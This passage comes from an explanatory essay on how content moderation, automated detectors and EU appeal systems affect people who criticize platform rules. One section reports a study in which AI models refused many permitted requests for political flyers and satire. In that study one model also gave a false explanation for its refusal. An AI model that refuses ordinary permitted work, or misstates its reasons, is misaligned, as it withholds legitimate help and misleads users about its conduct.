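One simulation run had 100,000 people, an average desired dissent of 0.25, an average boldness of 2 and uniform punishment. The authority started with a low tolerance but little surveillance or severity to back it up, so everyone did as they wished. Stricter enforcement would have meant punishing almost everybody, so the authority raised its tolerance until, after about 250 rounds, it permitted everything. It then lowered the tolerance a little at a time, and people with strong objections reduced their dissent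 at each step to stay within the limit. Meanwhile, surveillance and severity rose, which increased the expected punishment for returning to defiance. The boldest people held out for a while, and punishment costs peaked around round 750. By round 5,000, the authority had suppressed nearly all dissent.

In bolder populations, with an average boldness of 8, the authority had still not found a way to suppress dissent after 5,000 rounds and kept permitting nearly everything. Under proportional punishment, the authority silenced only populations whose average boldness was below about 1.2 and tolerated the rest. Under uniform punishment, it suppressed dissent in a much wider range of populations.

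The Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that mild penalties don't change what bold people do, so the authority uses resources to punish them and gains nothing. Daymude and colleagues conclude that dissent in the early rounds, while penalties are still mild, can keep an authority from moving to harsher ones. That is a reasonable reading of the simulations, but they did not isolate the effect of timing. The researchers kept each person's boldness the same throughout, so they did not test a population that was bold at first and timid later, or the reverse.

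The protection that boldness provides also depends on punishment being expensive, as in Daymude's example of a platform that has to hire moderators. Software makes each extra penalty cheap, and in the authority's formula, halving the cost of punishing has the same effect as doubling the authority's adamancy. The published runs all set adamancy to 1 and treat surveillance as free, which fits automated systems quite well. Daymude and colleagues treat a round as days or weeks long. At one round a day, 5,000 rounds would take nearly 14 years, but a platform that retunes its detector automatically could finish them much sooner.

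Most platforms lose something when their users go quiet, unlike the authority in Daymude and colleagues' work. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) simulates moderators whose goals also include maintaining activity and engagement and matching each penalty to the offence. It compares two such moderators with simpler ones on a platform of 10,000 users. In ordinary conditions, one never banned anyone and the other did so only briefly at the start, yet both kept harmful content at or close to its target. During a surge of harmful posts, both relied mainly on removals. The simulation concerns toxic posts rather than dissent, and its users don't plan around the rules. But it suggests that the drift towards total suppression comes partly from the narrow goals Daymude and colleagues gave their authority.

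### What happens when the assumptions fail

Nobody can observe what people would have said without the authority, so Daymude and colleagues had no data to test their model against. Instead, they offer examples that fit it, such as Hong Kong users deleting old posts after a new security law. Without such data, the model's assumptions are especially important.

The basic model assumes that people know the policy, but users of real platforms often don't. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described how TikTok can review a removed post and announce the result without the user learning which rule was at issue. Another said that companies withhold details because they fear people will game the system.

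Daymude and colleagues show that their formulas still work if each person acts on a guess about the policy. The guesses can matter as much as the policy itself. In the uniform example with a tolerance of 0.2, if everyone believes the severity is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, nobody defies and average expressed dissent falls from 0.37 to 0.18. A platform could therefore silence people by accident if rumours exaggerate its bans, and it could recover some of that dissent just by publishing its penalties.

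A second assumption is that the authority never punishes anyone who stayed within the limit. In practice, detectors make mistakes. If 10% of the people who stay within the limit are penalised anyway, obedience no longer guarantees safety, and the threshold for defiance in the same example falls from 0.71 to 0.63. But if the risk of a false accusation grows as people get closer to the limit, timid people may retreat from it. If that risk is 0.2 × *x* and severity is 0.6, each unit of permitted dissent carries an expected penalty of 0.12. Anyone whose boldness is below 0.12 would then rather say nothing, even though everything they wanted to say was allowed. People who warn about a forbidden subject or criticise the rule against it face this risk.

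The model also puts all dissent on one scale, so people can avoid a penalty only by dissenting less, when in practice they can also dissent in a different way. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models a post as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its features. If the filter would block the version a user most wants to publish, a user whose original message was acceptable moves to the nearest version that gets through. The activist with the breastfeeding photograph might post a drawing instead. When a close substitute exists, a one-dimensional model overstates how much the rule harms the dissenter. It does not overstate the harm much for this activist, because a drawing is a poor substitute when the point is that the platform should allow the photograph.

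A single scale also leaves out people's reasons, as the packer's scanner log does. The authority in the model counts all dissent as a loss and never considers whether a protester might be right. It sometimes tolerates more dissent, but only because punishment has become too much of a burden. The model can therefore predict how much dissent survives, but not whether an institution would learn anything from that dissent.

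Finally, people in the main model ignore one another. In a preliminary extension, Daymude and colleagues let people's desired dissent and boldness drift towards the average of their neighbours'. Everyone ended up at the same values. Because very bold people with strong objections were rare, they were usually pulled towards the cautious majority unless they were exceptionally well connected. Such averaging can't produce the sudden spread of protest sometimes seen in reality. The model also leaves out supporters of the authority, who might report dissenters or demand stricter rules.

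Other people can silence someone even when the authority would not. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) found that members of political communities on Reddit who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time, although the survey covered only topics that those communities considered acceptable. Many social media users who do speak tone down their opinions to suit the group, according to *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026). In the basic model, by contrast, everyone whose views are within the authority's tolerance expresses them in full.

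### Silence without a penalty

According to the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 theory of the "spiral of silence", people who believe that few others share their view tend to keep it to themselves, which makes the view look even rarer. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, show how moderation could set off a similar spiral even if it is neutral between political views and removes only toxic posts.

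The modeled platform has a majority group and a minority group, each with some users who write toxic posts. Readers dislike toxicity and also dislike posts from the other group. A number from 0 to 1, called affective polarization, sets how much dislike of the other group counts compared with dislike of toxicity. Users decide whether to post based partly on the likes and dislikes they expect.

When the platform removes toxic posts, more people see the remaining posts because they have less competition. A larger audience benefits writers who expect more likes than dislikes and hurts those who expect the reverse. For example, a platform might have two groups split 60 to 40, polarization at 0.5, and users who mind a dislike as much as they enjoy a like. A civil post gets a like from half the readers in the writer's own group and a dislike from a quarter of them, a net score of +0.25 per reader.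 In the other group the proportions are reversed, and the net score is −0.25. A majority writer can therefore expect 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25, or +0.05 per reader, and a minority writer can expect −0.05. Moderation thus encourages the majority to post more and the minority to post less, even when their posts break no rules.

With this split, moderation encourages civil writers in one group and discourages those in the other when polarization is between about 0.42 and 0.63. It encourages both groups below that range and discourages both above it. Bao and Liu also find that stricter moderation widens the gap in how well the platform serves the two groups of readers. All readers see less abuse, but for minority readers a larger share of what remains comes from the other side.

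The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. If a fifth of the users in this example are toxic, split evenly between the two groups, removing every toxic post raises the share of civil majority users who post from 51.3% to 51.5% and lowers the minority's share from 48.7% to 48.5%. A more lopsided platform would produce larger changes in both groups, while higher polarization would increase the minority's loss but reduce the majority's gain. All these numbers depend on how much weight the model gives to users' other reasons for posting, so they are not a forecast.

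In the model by Daymude and colleagues, people hold back because they fear the authority, so a lighter penalty or a higher tolerance can help. In Bao and Liu's model, minority writers hold back because they fear other users. An auditor who checked the platform's removals for political bias would find none, and relaxing the rule would bring back the abuse. Reducing hostile reactions would work better. If dislikes counted only half as much as likes, for instance because the platform removed the most abusive replies, civil writers in both groups of the 60–40 example would post more after moderation.

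Bao and Liu's argument has some indirect support. Zhao and colleagues found that people with minority opinions were less likely to share them in Reddit communities with stricter moderation, and more likely to share them in communities they saw as diverse. These are correlations, and strict moderators may have discouraged people in other ways. Bao and Liu's argument also concerns a political minority. The activist who objects to a platform's rule on nudity may belong to the political majority there, and would be at risk in their model only if most other users disliked the protest itself.

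## Writing rules and setting detectors that do not mistake dissent for abuse

In Bao and Liu's model, minority writers go quiet even though the platform removes nothing they wrote. Critics of a rule face a more direct risk, because a detector may misclassify their criticism as a breach and delete it. How often that happens depends largely on how the designer words the rule, how much context the detector gets, what confidence score it requires before acting, and which cases the designer sends to a person.

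### How software reaches a decision

The simplest detector is a list of forbidden words. Reddit's volunteer moderators can use a tool called AutoModerator to remove any comment that contains a listed word. A platform can also check uploaded files against digital fingerprints, called hashes, of material it has already banned. This finds copies well, but a hash contains no information about why someone posted the copy.

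To train a classifier, people label thousands of posts as breaches or non-breaches, and a program adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier then scores each new post, say from 0 to 1, and the platform removes any post that scores above a threshold. The classifier learns the wording common in posts labeled as breaches and never receives the rule itself, so a word that appears mostly in abuse raises the score of other posts that contain it.

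A language-model moderator receives the rule and the post in a prompt and judges whether the post should stay. It can take account of a caption, an earlier message or a written exception if the prompt includes them. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), calls this better grasp of context perhaps the main advantage over older classifiers. Wisniak also cites a 2024 experiment in which one such moderator correctly passed 92.3% of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of those that broke the rules. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current performance.

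### Wording the rule

Moderators disagree most about rules that require them to guess what someone meant. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit comments that moderators disagreed about with undisputed ones. Among cases with a logged reason, trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed ones and 5% of the undisputed ones. Harassment, hate speech and brigading, in which users of one community enter another as a group to disrupt it, were also more common among the disputed cases. Moderators rarely disagreed about links or formatting, such as the maximum length of a title.

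A designer can't turn harassment into a formatting rule, because harassment depends on what people are saying. A word list matches only letters, so using one to detect harassment produces absurd results. In one community that had banned discussion of transgender topics, the filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". Elsewhere, a filter for racism removed a comment whose writer had jokingly called themselves a "europoor".

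A rule is more useful when it specifies which uses of a word or image it bans. A rule that bans "slurs" covers both the person who shouts one and the person who reports having been called one. A rule against using a slur to attack someone, with an exception for quoting it to report, criticize or discuss it, covers only the first person. The platform in the earlier example could likewise ban sexual images instead of listing body parts, and state that it allows breastfeeding and health education.

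A harasser can exploit an exception by putting an insult in quotation marks and claiming to be discussing it. The designer can limit this by attaching test cases to each rule, including posts that should stay up although they look like breaches and posts that only appear to qualify for an exception. Moderators and software can then work from the same cases, and critics can object to specific ones.

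### Giving the detector enough context

Several kinds of legitimate post share their most conspicuous features with abuse.

| Kind of post | Example | What it shares with a breach | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Someone posts a threat they received and asks for help | Every word of the threat | The surrounding text, and who sent the threat to whom |
| Counterspeech | A reply repeats a hateful claim in order to rebut it | The claim | The rest of the reply and the post it answers |
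| Satire | A writer praises a cruel policy in ridiculous terms | The literal meaning | The writer's other posts, and knowledge of current events |
| Documentation | A witness uploads film of an attack on civilians | The same images that the attackers might publish | The caption and the history of the account |
| Reclaimed slur | A gay man uses a slur for himself and his friends | The word | Who is speaking, and to whom |

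A detector given only the post will misjudge many of these however well its engineers train it. For quotations and replies, the platform can fix this fairly easily by including the rest of the conversation, which it already has. Errors about documentation are harder to fix and can do serious harm. Wisniak cites YouTube's removal of footage from the war in Syria as an example of how automated moderation affects people who record human rights violations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quotes Human Rights Watch's warning that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing this way.

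Wisniak points out that whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable depends on the speaker's identity as well as the setting, and cites research that found excessive moderation in LGBTQ discussion spaces. To check identity, however, a platform would have to record who is gay or belongs to an ethnic minority, and some of the users with most to fear from such a list are dissenters. Letting a community set its own exception avoids the list, but doesn't help a member of the group who uses the word elsewhere.

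Even neutral mentions of a group can set off a detector. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services on a benchmark of texts related to nine identity groups. The services were more likely to wrongly flag acceptable text when it concerned these groups. The mistakes followed stereotypes. Text about disability tended to trigger categories for self-harm or health, while text about religions other than Christianity tended to trigger those for violence or hate. Someone protesting that a self-harm rule silences disabled people has to mention disability, and that mention alone makes the protest more likely to be wrongly flagged.

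Wisniak argues that language models handle conflicts and other crises badly because their training data contain few examples, and that they may misread irony or miss a new slur. Some of this weakness comes from training on fixed data, and a platform can reduce it by adding current information to the prompt. The platform would need someone who follows the events closely enough to write that information.

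### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule, 10,000 criticize the rule in similar words, and 980,000 do neither. Its detector catches 90% of the breaches, 5% of the critical posts and 0.02% of the rest, so the platform removes 9,000 breaches, 500 critical posts and 196 others. The detector's precision is 9,000 out of 9,696, or about 93%, between the figures that Facebook and YouTube report for themselves.

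Yet the detector is 250 times as likely to remove an innocent critical post as any other innocent post. Critics wrote about 1% of the innocent posts but 72% of those wrongly removed. The detector's high precision hides this disparity because most of the posts it removes are real breaches.

The platform could raise the threshold. Suppose the detector then flags 80% of the breaches, 2% of the critical posts and 0.005% of the rest. Or the platform could use both thresholds, removing posts above the higher one automatically and having people read those between the two. In the table, these reviewers are assumed to be right nine times out of ten.

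| Setting | Breaches removed | Critical posts removed | Other innocent posts removed | Precision | Posts that people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 9,000 | 500 | 196 | 93% | 0 |
| Higher threshold | 8,000 | 200 | 49 | 97% | 0 |
| Review between the two | 8,900 | 230 | 64 | 97% | 1,447 |

Raising the threshold saves 300 critical posts but leaves another 1,000 breaches online. That tradeoff might be good for a rule against crude language but terrible for one against death threats. Having reviewers read 1,447 posts saves most of those critical posts and still removes most of those breaches, although real reviewers would probably make more mistakes on the critical posts than on the others.

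At the higher threshold, a critical post is 400 times as likely to be removed as another innocent post, up from 250, even though the detector removes fewer critical posts. A designer who looked only at the ratio would pick the lower threshold, which removes more criticism. The share of critical posts removed is a better target, and the ratio is useful mainly as a warning that the errors are concentrated on one group.

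Finding that share requires testing the detector on critical posts specifically. A random sample of 1,000 innocent posts would include about ten critical ones, and the detector would most likely remove one of them or none. If the designer ran the detector on 1,000 critical posts instead, it would remove about 50.

The number of critical posts can also rise faster than a platform adjusts its detector. If a campaign raised the number of critical posts from 10,000 to 100,000 in every million, the platform would remove 5,000 of them at the lower threshold, and precision would fall to about 63%. A platform that tested its detector in a quiet month would not discover this until a protest was under way. It could prepare by setting a limit in advance, for example by switching from removal to review whenever the number of flagged posts about one subject rises sharply.

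### Deciding which cases go to a person

Reviewers who see only posts in the band of uncertain scores will miss the detector's confident mistakes. In the example, 200 critical posts score above the higher threshold, perhaps because they quote the worst abuse word for word. The platform could also have a person review every flagged post that mentions the rule, the moderators or the platform itself, whatever its score.

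The Reddit study gives some idea of what happens when people check software's decisions. Alipour and colleagues used logs from 24 communities, mostly political or controversial, that had chosen to publish them. The logs contain nearly 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content over the five years up to November 2022. A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, and 46% of those actions were in cases involving a bot.

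In disputed cases, bots that acted first removed the item 95% of the time, while people who acted first approved it 69% of the time. A person usually restored what the bot had removed in these cases, but that could happen only if someone reviewed the removal. In political communities, AutoModerator deleted comments for words such as "idiot", including one whose writer was describing their own scrolling, and moderators seldom reversed these deletions. They may have agreed with the strict filter, or nobody may have checked. The log would look the same either way, so the dispute rate doesn't measure how often the filter was wrong.

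Complaints about moderators, rules and the fairness of enforcement were a prominent theme in the disputed comments. Moderators who reviewed these comments were judging criticism of themselves. A platform can avoid this by assigning such comments to someone who neither wrote the rule nor made the decision being criticized.

Alipour and colleagues also tested whether language models could settle the disputes. They gave six models each comment with its community's name, description and rules, and compared the models' answers with the moderators' final decisions. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance on approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed, 0.59 on disputes involving a bot, and about 0.51 on disputes among people.

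They conclude that more capable models may not be enough, because the text of the hardest comments gives little indication of the outcome. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since the models saw each comment without the conversation around it, and newer models have since overtaken all six. When people disagreed, the "correct" answer was whatever the last moderator did, so a low score there may show that the community had no settled rule to apply.

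For the same reason, one person's review doesn't reliably settle a case. More than half of the disputed actions were in cases that involved only people. Moderators who reversed a colleague had only 51 more days of experience on average, which is weak support for the view that experts were correcting beginners. Two independent reviewers would be safer than one for posts that criticize a rule, and the post should stay up if they disagree and the harm is not urgent. If reviewers keep splitting over the same clause, its author should rewrite it.

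### What a model brings with it

Most platforms that moderate with language models adapt one of a few existing models instead of building their own. Wisniak warns that these platforms can inherit the original model's mistakes. If a developer's model wrongly treated pro-Palestinian users as terrorists, every platform that used it would tend to silence the same people unless its own engineers noticed and corrected the problem. ECNL's summary of the research, *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, adds that training data often contain too little material about protests and dissident speech.

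The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that popular models treat political criticism unevenly. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not. The models refused 34% of the requests about the first five places and 14% of those about the other five. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the rate for China alone was 45%. The requests were in English and came from an address in Australia, so Chinese or Thai law did not obviously apply to them.

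The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The Board could not determine the cause, which might lie in the training data, in later training or in deliberate restrictions. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because several models also refused requests about Taiwan unusually often, and criticism is legal there. The gap did not extend to every kind of request. The models refused to give opinions on governments in both groups about equally often, and they refused nearly all requests for material about violence.

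Some models gave reasons that didn't match their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once explaining that it could not do this for any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump. A platform that lets a language model both make a decision and write the notice may therefore send users a confident but false explanation. The notice should at least quote the clause and the flagged passage so that the user can compare them.

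The study tested models as writers, and a model that refuses to write a flyer might still leave one online as a moderator. A platform can test its detector by giving it the same critical post several times, changing only the target. If the detector allows the post when it attacks Chile's president but removes it when it attacks the Saudi crown prince or the platform's own chief executive, its treatment of criticism depends on the target.

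### What automation does better

Abuse that stays online also silences people. Wisniak notes that women and marginalized groups often censor themselves or leave a platform when it fails to remove hate speech and harassment. If a platform switched off its detectors to protect critics, the resulting abuse could drive other dissenters away.

EFF is generally critical of automated moderation, but accepts that it can also spare moderators from viewing horrific material, poorly paid work that severely harms their mental health. The relief is partial, since the workers who label training data see similar material.

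The Reddit figures are less damning for bots than they first appear. Bots took 44% of all actions, and at least 86% of their actions were in cases nobody disputed. Much of that work involved spam and formatting, which even crude filters handle well. People often disagreed with one another, and Wisniak thinks more accurate language models could make decisions more consistent and more narrowly targeted, for instance by labeling a post instead of removing it.

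Consistent enforcement also repeats mistakes, and Wisniak points out that a single one in an automated system can affect millions of users. More capable software can hurt dissenters too. Some users write "unalive" for "suicide" or "le$bean" for "lesbian" to get past filters, and Wisniak cites research in which a language model decoded up to 98.5% of such altered terms when it had context. That helps a platform catch people who disguise abuse, but activists also alter words to protect posts about human rights violations from wrongful removal. Once the software can decode those words, the altered spelling no longer protects the posts, and whether they stay up depends on how accurately the software classifies their meaning.

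ECNL therefore sees less promise in letting language models remove posts than in using them to sort difficult cases for human moderators, explain decisions, speed up appeals and look for recurring errors. This approach is too cautious for clear and urgent breaches such as death threats, which can do harm while they wait for review. But it is a sensible starting point for rules whose critics use language similar to that of the people who break them.

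### A rule against cruelty to a chatbot

People can disagree about whether a rule protects anyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets the conditions for using its AI model, Claude. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, a version dated November 12, 2026 forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as saying the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Common kinds of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing are exempt.

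If the rule is meant to protect the models themselves, it depends on the possibility that their treatment matters morally. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. The A.V. Club mocks the idea in its headline, *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*.

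Anthropic has made part of the enforcement public. According to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026), the main measure is for Claude to end the conversation, and the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans for this conduct. But the policy's general enforcement clause, which applies to every rule, lets Anthropic warn users or restrict, suspend or terminate their access if it suspects a violation. The clause mentions detection and monitoring by a safeguards team but doesn't explain how the team would identify this breach. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, before the rule existed, so the figure doesn't show how often the company enforces it.

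The rule leaves considerable room for dissent. Users can tell Claude that it feels nothing and that the policy is silly, because pushback is exempt. The words "sustained" and "needless" keep a single outburst from counting as a breach. Users who do breach the rule lose a conversation, which is a much lighter sanction than losing an account.

The difficult case is a user who insults the model at length to show that the rule is absurd. That user has a purpose, but the exemption depends on someone recognizing it, and the transcript may look exactly like idle cruelty. Claude is both the target of the insults and the software that decides when to end the conversation, though that matters little while the sanction is so light. Before suspending an account, Anthropic should have a person read the conversation and ask the user for an explanation. If the user answers that the rule protects nothing,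 the reviewer should pass that answer on to whoever can change the rule, even if the suspension stands.

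## Running appeals and judging whether they work

Even a well-tested detector removes some posts that only criticize a rule, and the people who wrote them then depend on appeals. The Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms in the European Union to hear complaints about their decisions and publish figures on the results. Those figures show that complaints often succeed for people who broke no rule, but they are much less encouraging for people who broke a rule because they think it is wrong.

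### The notice and the complaint

An appeal starts with the statement of reasons that Article 17 requires. The platform must name the clause, explain the breach, and tell the activist with the breastfeeding photograph how long the restriction lasts and where to seek redress. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, it must also say, where relevant, whether it acted on someone's report of illegal content or on its own initiative. That can help the activist find out whether opponents are reporting the protest.

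The duty to give reasons has an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. A protest isn't commercial, but a filter may classify it as spam if a hundred activists post the same picture. If the platform then treats the activists as spammers, they may never get a notice and may not know there is anything to appeal.

The activist can then complain to the platform under Article 20. "Appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decision, and software may not make it alone, though software can still sort the complaints and draft the replies. The Act doesn't require the reviewer to be different from the person who made the original decision.

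It also doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on each case. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, or about 84,000 a day. At two minutes each, 350 people working eight hours a day could review them all, while at ten minutes each, TikTok would need about 1,750. Two minutes is enough to see that a photograph shows a nipple, but hardly enough to consider an argument that the rule is wrong.

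Some complaint forms don't let users make an argument. In October 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta's appeals make it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. A form without a text box can still correct an obvious mistake, but users can't use it to give their reasons, which are all that distinguishes a protest from an ordinary breach.

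People who reported a post and want it removed can use Article 20 too. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) found that people facing online abuse got incomplete feedback and no reference numbers, and in some cases had no internal complaint procedure to use. Without a reference number, they could hardly follow up on a decision or keep evidence of it.

### Taking the dispute outside the platform

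Article 21 lets the activist choose any certified dispute body, which has to be independent of both platforms and users. The activist doesn't have to complain to the platform first and can go to court at any stage. The review is free or costs a nominal fee. If the activist wins, the platform pays the body's fees. An activist who loses owes the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith, so someone with a weak case risks little except time.

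The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex, and its decision does not bind either side. Platforms must engage in good faith, but they may refuse a dispute if an earlier one about the same information and the same grounds has already ended. If members of a campaign all post the same photograph, a platform might try to use that clause to refuse the other members' disputes once one member has lost.

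Many disputes never get a hearing. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success.)

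User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. This step alone ended 35.8% of completed cases, although the share was about 2% at one platform and more than half at another. If a dissenter's reasons did not fit on the platform's own form, this may be the first time anyone at the company reads them.

### Complaints that count as abuse

Article 23 requires platforms to stop handling complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn them first and can suspend handling only for a reasonable period. It must also consider how many such complaints the person filed, what share of the total they made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

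Suppose the activist posts 20 photographs and appeals every removal, arguing that the rule is wrong. A reviewer who asks only whether each photograph broke the rule will reject all 20 appeals, and may then treat the activist as a nuisance. The activist's best defense against this is sincere intent. A designer could avoid the problem by logging the 20 appeals as one challenge to the rule and answering it once.

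Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025 and counted 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them, more than one for every five complaints it decided. The totals don't show how many of the suspended complainants were spammers and how many were people who kept raising the same grievance.

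The same platforms imposed 438 suspensions for unfounded notices, which are reports that someone else's content is illegal. Even excluding YouTube, they blocked over 300 times as many people for bad appeals as for bad notices. Opponents who report a protest in bulk therefore seem much less likely to be blocked than protesters who appeal in bulk. The comparison is rough because the count may omit reports that cite only a platform's own rules.

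### How often platforms reverse themselves

The European Commission's figure of 30% for reversed decisions covers the first two years of the Digital Services Act but isn't broken down by platform. Until recently, platforms' figures were difficult to compare because they were reported in such different ways. A standard format took effect in July 2025, and the first reports to use it came out in February 2026, according to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

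Maynard's compilation comes from those reports. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in six months and reversed the original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
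| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | About 36% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

The figure for Facebook and Instagram combines separate rates of 30.1% and 39.9%. Marketplaces have the highest rates, but many complaints there probably concern product listings and have little to do with dissent.

A high or low reversal rate doesn't by itself show that appeals work. SHEIN's high rate may reflect fair reviewers or a careless detector. YouTube's low rate may mean that it makes few mistakes, or that its reviewers approve whatever the software did. People also choose which decisions to contest, so the reversal rate doesn't measure how often decisions are wrong. But someone whose post TikTok or Meta removed by mistake has good reason to complain.

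Most people don't appeal. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* puts TikTok's removals in the same six months at 112 million. Even if every complaint to TikTok had been about a different one of those removals, users would have contested only about one in seven.

Far fewer people take their disputes to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes at all very large platforms in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided, or one for every 1,800 they rejected. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard suggests that the cases that get this far may be stronger, or that platforms may review their own decisions too leniently. Either could be true, but a simpler explanation accounts for much of the gap.

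### Wins that nobody reviewed

Appeals Centre Europe is a Dublin-based body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. When it receives an eligible dispute, it asks the platform for the post in question, or for the last post that led to a suspension. If the platform doesn't supply the post within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor.

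Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 covers 10,285 decisions. Reviewers saw the content in 2,907 of these, siding with the user in 1,714 and with the platform in 1,193. The other 7,378, or 72%, were default decisions in the user's favor. Users therefore won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which reviewers saw the content.

The gap varies greatly by type of dispute. The first three rows of the table are approximate. The suspensions row is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it includes a few cases about pages and groups.

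| What the platform did | Decisions | Defaults | User won on review | User won, counting defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left reported content up | 3,250 | 1,100 | 63% | 75% |
| Removed content | 1,800 | 1,200 | 52% | 84% |
| Suspended an account | 5,200 | 5,100 | 35% | 98% |
| All disputes | 10,285 | 7,378 | 59% | 88% |

Suspended users did worst when someone reviewed their cases, but they appear to do best when defaults are counted, because platforms almost never supplied the material. Meta provided content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Reviewers sided with about 45 suspended users in all, fewer than one in 100 of the people who got a decision on a suspension.

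Nobody can tell how the defaults would have been decided on review. The share of the 10,285 cases that users deserved to win could be anywhere from 17%, if the platforms were right in every default, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one. The 59% rate is a reasonable guess only if the defaults resemble the reviewed cases, but most defaults concern suspensions, where the rate on review was much lower.

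Platforms may also have chosen which material to send. Some told the Appeals Centre that they could not find the content, and some sent only the short biography from the user's profile. YouTube's defense, quoted in the AFP story *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, was that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive user data. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has sent its first items.

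News reports can easily make default rulings look like findings that the platform was wrong. When the Appeals Centre published its earlier figures in October 2025, RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that it had ruled for users in over three-quarters of its decisions. RTÉ did explain that about two-thirds of those rulings were defaults, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would conclude that platforms are nearly always wrong. User Rights' figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those that got a substantive legal review.

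The rule on defaults rightly aims to stop platforms from winning by ignoring the dispute body. But a default doesn't establish that the user was right, and the platform can ignore it too. The Appeals Centre hears every week from frustrated users who expected a review. A dispute body should therefore report defaults separately, as a measure of how well each platform cooperates.

Even the 59% figure should be read carefully, because about three-quarters of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted someone else's content removed. Among people contesting the removal of their own content or the suspension of their own account, the rate was about 49%, which is the more relevant figure for a dissenter whom the platform has punished.

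Users can also win an appeal and still not get their post or account back. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok's final handling of content matched User Rights' decisions in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't get consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions. Judging an appeal system requires knowing how many people got a review, won it and then had their post or account restored, because every other figure can look good while that one is close to zero.

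### Hate speech that stayed online

Platforms also fail to enforce their rules. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up content that someone had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with 70% of them. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

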